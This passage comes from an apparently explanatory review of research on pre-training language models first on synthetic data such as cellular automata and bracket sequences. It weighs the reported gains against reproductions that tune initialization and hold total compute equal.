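| OpenWebMath (mathematics) | 8.11 | 7.91 | 8.14 | 7.70 | 5.1% |
| CodeParrot (program code) | 1.92 | 1.85 | 1.89 | 1.84 | 4.2% |

A perplexity of 14.66 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among about 15 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which makes relative differences look larger. The 5.7% improvement in perplexity on web pages corresponds to a 2.2% improvement in loss, which is still far larger than the spread across the four random seeds. On code, training first on brackets worked almost as well as training first on automata.

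On OpenWebText, the gain was 8.6% for a model with 400 million parameters and 5.8% for one with 3 billion. On FineWeb-Edu, it grew from 4% at 1.6 billion parameters to 6% at 3 billion. The larger FineWeb-Edu model also learned 1.6 times as fast, matching the ordinary model's final perplexity after about 62% as many tokens, including the automaton tokens.

An early stage on web text gave little or no benefit, even when it was ten times as long as the automaton stage. However, Lee and colleagues restarted the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule between stages, which puts a text control at a disadvantage. Stern and colleagues found that a model going from one text collection to another ends up worse with this restart than if it trains straight through. The restart may still be necessary when the data change from automata to text.

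The gains on reasoning tests were smaller and less consistent. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% with ordinary training to 37.9% with automaton pre-training. The bracket model reached 37.4%, statistically indistinguishable from the automaton model. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the gain over ordinary training was not significant. On BIG-bench Lite, a mix of reasoning tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. With a single attempt, the automaton model scored 15.0% and the ordinary model 15.4%, so the gain depends on allowing several attempts.

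### What carried over

To find out which weights mattered, Lee and colleagues reset one type of layer to random values after the automaton stage and then trained on text as before. Resetting the attention layers hurt performance most on both web pages and code. Resetting the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, improved performance on web pages and made almost no difference on code.

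In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found a different division between layers. They generated synthetic data with simple procedures such as sorting a list, removing duplicates, matching brackets and running rule 110. Attention layers mattered more for pure code, and feed-forward layers for natural language. Which layers carry the benefit therefore seems to depend on the synthetic data, so Lee's result may not hold for other generators.

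Lee and colleagues also looked for induction heads, parts of an attention layer that continue a repeated pattern. If A was followed by B earlier in a sequence and A appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B. They fed each model a random sequence twice in a row and scored each head on how strongly it attended to the right earlier token, compared with a sequence that did not repeat. They counted a head as an induction head if its score was above the 99th percentile for untrained models. The models trained on automata had 22 times as many induction heads as untrained ones.

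By that definition, about 1% of the heads in an untrained model count as induction heads. The 1.6-billion-parameter model has 768 heads (24 layers of 32), so 1% is about eight, and the 22-fold increase after automaton training brings the number to about 170. Automaton training clearly produces heads that copy from context. But models trained on text develop induction heads too, and the comparison was only with untrained models, so it doesn't show whether training on automata produces more of these heads than training on the same amount of text.

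### Complexity, but no measured transition

Lee and colleagues did not measure damage spreading, correlation length or avalanches in their automata. A 12 × 12 grid is small for such measurements, since a disturbance can cross it in six steps.

The filter also sets a minimum gzip ratio of 50% but no maximum. If the program stores each token in two bytes, pure noise has a ratio of about 83%, because each token carries 13.3 bits of information in 16 bits of space. Automata above 50% would then range from moderately repetitive to pure noise. The filter removes orderly automata but keeps chaotic ones, so it doesn't select specifically for the edge of chaos.

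Lee and colleagues then compared automata with gzip ratios of 20–30%, 30–40%, 40–50% and above 50%. Models later trained on web pages gained most from automata above 50%, and models later trained on code gained most from those at 30–40%. The texts themselves have gzip ratios of 60–70% for web pages and mathematics and 32% for code. Lee and colleagues suggest matching the complexity of the synthetic data to that of the target data.

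The results fit the matching idea better than the idea that critical automata are always best for pre-training, since in that case one band should have won for every text. But the evidence is limited to two kinds of text in four bands. The agreement between 32% and the 30–40% band may also be partly luck, since a gzip ratio depends on how the data are stored. Because the top band has no upper limit, the experiment can't show where the benefit for web pages starts to fall.

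The benefit of two-state automata kept growing as models trained on more of their output, while the benefit of automata with 10 or 15 states peaked and levelled off. The automata with more states produce less compressible data, so they should have had the advantage if the least compressible data were always best for learning web text.

Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, provide better evidence that the benefit falls off at high complexity. They trained language models first on sequences generated by 1,000 recurrent networks with random, fixed weights, then on text in which a share of the tokens had been replaced with random ones. With 30% of the text replaced, sequences from networks with 64 hidden units helped most, and the gain almost disappeared with 512 or 1,024 units. Sequences of independent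 random tokens worked no better than skipping the first stage.

The benefit also depended on the number of generators. One or ten gave little benefit, and a clear gain appeared at around 100. Guo and colleagues conclude that synthetic data should be "learnable but not trivial" and come from many sources. This supports the general argument for intermediate complexity, but they varied the size of the generators, not their distance from a transition. The weak results with few generators are also a reason to expect less from a model trained on a single rule.

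To test directly whether criticality matters beyond compressibility, an experimenter could sort random automata by how far damage spreads, build ordered, near-critical and chaotic groups with the same average gzip ratio, and pre-train one set of models on each group. Criticality would matter if the near-critical group prepared models best for several kinds of text.

### A better start for the baseline

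Stern and colleagues repeated one of Lee's experiments with the released code, training a 400-million-parameter model on 164 million automaton tokens and then about 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText. Perplexity improved by 5.4%, compared with the 8.6% Lee and colleagues had reported. Stern and colleagues attribute the difference to details of the model and the data split that Lee's paper does not specify.

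The gap closed when Stern and colleagues reduced the standard deviation of the initial token embeddings from 1, the value in the original code, to 0.02. The original code already used 0.02 for most other weights, and 0.02 is also the default for Llama models in Hugging Face's widely used software. This change alone improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, enough to match an automaton model that had trained for longer.

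They did not establish why the scale matters so much. One possibility is that skip connections carry the token vectors through the whole network, so very large random vectors drown out what the early layers add. The automaton stage used the same large embeddings, so it would have let the other layers adapt to them before training on text.

Lee and colleagues tested whether training on automata helps merely by improving the starting weights. Their 400-million-parameter model reached a perplexity of 17.83 without the early stage and 16.32 with it. A fresh model given random weights with the same simple statistics as the automaton-trained ones reached 17.77. Another, initialized with a formula that makes untrained attention layers resemble trained ones, reached 17.81. These controls rule out simple weight statistics and the formula's attention patterns as explanations for the gain, but neither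 control changed the scale of the embeddings.

As another control, Jiang and colleagues shuffled the pre-trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. The benefit on small arithmetic and recall tasks largely disappeared, and shuffling the synthetic sequences before training also removed it. So an early training stage can put real structure into a network. Stern's result is compatible with this, because a model with good starting weights may learn the same structure from text soon enough that the head start stops mattering.

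One weakness of the reproduction is that Stern and colleagues did not search again for the best amount of automaton data after changing the embeddings. They ran that search in a separate experiment on 336-million-parameter models, using three ways of initializing the weights and adding different amounts of synthetic training to a fixed amount of text training.

With 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, models pre-trained on either automata or brackets did better than the best ordinary model. The best automaton stage was 500 million tokens in both cases, ten times the smaller amount of text and five times the larger. With 1 billion tokens of text, the advantage disappeared under the starting weights that gave every method its lowest loss, which set the scale of each weight matrix from its shape and start the output of each block at zero.

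With the other two kinds of starting weights, training on automata first still helped at 1 billion tokens, but changing the starting weights could work at least as well. The kind that worked best in this experiment was not the best of the three on the 400-million-parameter Llama model, so the best choice has to be found separately for each architecture.

### Automata against text at equal compute

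Extra training on synthetic data costs compute that could have gone to text. Stern and colleagues therefore fixed the total number of arithmetic operations and gave automata 0%, 1% or 5% of it, tuning the model size and training settings separately for each case. The table gives the loss on unseen web text, in bits per byte, for three budgets:

| Share of compute spent on automata | 1 × 10¹⁸ operations | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
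|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9794 | 0.9234 | 0.8733 |
| 1% | 0.9803 | 0.9239 | 0.8751 |
| 5% | 0.9830 | 0.9272 | 0.8765 |

Training on text alone gave a lower loss every time. When 5% of the compute went to automata, loss was 0.37% to 0.41% higher, a small gap but more than ten times the spread between seeds. Going by the top row, loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.052, so discarding 5% of the compute would raise it by only about 0.27%. By this measure, the automaton stage had no benefit.

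The same held for brackets, for program code, and for a synthetic language that Stern and colleagues designed to make a model look up names declared earlier in a document. When text was limited to 100 million different tokens, a model still did better training on them repeatedly than replacing part of that training with synthetic data. The result also held in a much longer run, where a model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens, half a billion of them synthetic in the comparison runs.

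The few exceptions were on benchmarks. At the smallest of the three budgets, models trained first on a small amount of code or of the look-up language scored higher on a suite of 22 tests. A model trained first on ordinary web text scored about as high, so the gain was probably not specific to synthetic data.

### What happens when text begins

Stern and colleagues also kept testing the models on the synthetic data after the switch to text. They could do this because automata, brackets and text shared one vocabulary in these runs. The models got worse at predicting the synthetic sequences as soon as text training started. The same happened to their predictions of code, although many of the tokens in code also occur in ordinary text.

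Making 5% of every batch synthetic throughout training prevented the forgetting, and the models continued to improve with the same total compute. Their loss on text did not improve significantly, but Stern and colleagues had not tuned these runs, so a better schedule might still help.

A model could forget what the automaton tokens do but keep something useful it learned from them, such as a general circuit for copying from context. The loss on synthetic data, which Stern and colleagues use as a stand-in for retained skill, is therefore an imperfect measure. Counting induction heads with Lee's method before and after the switch to text would be more direct.

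### Results on the other side

The strongest evidence that synthetic pre-pre-training helps at scale comes from Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They trained models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters on four mixtures of web text, code and mathematics. The synthetic stage before this lasted 500 training steps, or about a billion tokens, mostly brackets. They tested the models on ten benchmarks covering reading, science and common sense.

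Training on brackets first raised the average score by 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion. The same number of extra steps on ordinary text changed the score by −0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 points at those sizes. The gain lasted in 3-billion-parameter runs extended to 100 billion tokens of text. On one mixture, the model trained on brackets first scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the ordinary model scored 62.0 after 84 billion. At 7 billion parameters, the average gain was 0.6 points.

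Yamaguchi and colleagues tested automata only at 3 billion parameters, where pre-training on them raised the average by 1.2 points and helped on three of the four mixtures. Automata gave the largest improvement of any synthetic task on a test of repeating a word list from earlier in the text. Grammar scores rose and fell without a clear pattern, so they rejected Hu's explanation that synthetic languages teach something like grammar. They argue instead that useful synthetic tasks train a model to find a specific earlier position, such as the matching bracket in a bracket sequence or the same block in an automaton's previous grid.

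This account fits Lee's findings on attention and induction heads, and it does not involve criticality. An orderly automaton whose blocks rarely change would also train a model to look back 38 tokens. But the evidence for the account is mixed. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that training on removing duplicates from a list, a task that needs no exact position, lowered the benchmark average by 7.2 points, which supports the account. Jiang and colleagues had found the same kind of task helpful for both language and code. The two experiments differ in model, sequence length and amount of data, and nobody has worked out which difference matters.

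Jiang and colleagues reported that, with synthetic data making up only 0.1% to 0.3% of the total, their models matched ordinary training using 55% of the usual data on web text, 67% on code and 86% on mathematics. In a test with small models, rule 110 helped with adding numbers whose digits were in reverse order. Guo and colleagues reported that a model with 1 billion parameters needed up to 49% fewer text tokens when 15% of the text was noise. They also found gains on clean text, but these grew as the text got noisier. Stern and colleagues did not test deliberately corrupted text, so their results don't directly show whether the gains grow with noise.

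There is also a theoretical reason to expect some transfer. As Lee and colleagues summarise it, Peter Bloem's *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) found that training first on the output of random recurrent networks speeds up later training. Bloem treats this pre-training as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs every program that could have produced the data and favours short ones. This argument supports using a wide variety of computations, but it gives no reason to prefer those near a phase transition.

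*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) suggests caution about how far these gains extend. It reports experiments that trained models on bracket data before text in six European languages. The smallest models were tested on 48 combinations of language, bracket type and tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), with three random seeds each. Brackets helped in all three runs for 20 combinations and hurt in all three for six. In the other 22, they helped or hurt depending on the seed. English was the most reliable, with a consistent gain in seven of eight combinations. The study did not test automata, but Yamaguchi's automaton result rests on single runs and could also depend on the seed. Lee's four seeds agreed closely, so this kind of instability is not a good objection to Lee's original result.

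Gu and colleagues found that differences between synthetic data generators shrink with more training on real data. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite the program that generates the synthetic data and kept the versions that helped most. The improved programs beat the alternatives by 0.78 to 1.55 points of perplexity after 2,000 steps of later training, but by only 0.06 to 0.14 after 20,000. The models had just 690,000 parameters, but the pattern matches Stern's finding that a gain at 50 million tokens of text can disappear by 1 billion.

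### Where the dispute stands

Stern and colleagues accept that synthetic data can help when text is scarce and the synthetic stage is added to the text training rather than replacing part of it. None of the studies that favour an early stage compares it with text alone at equal compute while also tuning the ordinary model's starting weights. The best available evidence therefore suggests that training on automata first does not achieve a lower loss on ordinary text than a well-tuned model that uses the same compute on text.

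The results for larger models are less settled. Stern and colleagues describe their longest run as comparable to or larger than earlier experiments in compute. But by a rough measure, parameters multiplied by tokens, Lee's 3-billion-parameter run on 98 billion tokens and Yamaguchi's on 100 billion were both nearly seven times as large. Yamaguchi and colleagues also measured benchmark scores, which may not change in step with loss. However, they used one scheme for the starting weights throughout, so a better scheme might have closed their gap as it closed Lee's.

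Dan Lee and Seungwook Han, the two lead researchers on the original study, advised Stern and colleagues to try a different optimiser for the synthetic stage. The change improved results for automata and brackets when text was scarce, but made no difference at 1 billion tokens with the best starting weights.

An experiment that could settle the matter is feasible for a well-funded group. The group would train 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, with and without an automaton stage, at both embedding scales, with three seeds for each combination, and count the automaton stage toward the total compute. The 12 runs would use 1.2 trillion tokens, only slightly more than the 1.07 trillion that Yamaguchi and colleagues already used in their experiments with models of that size.
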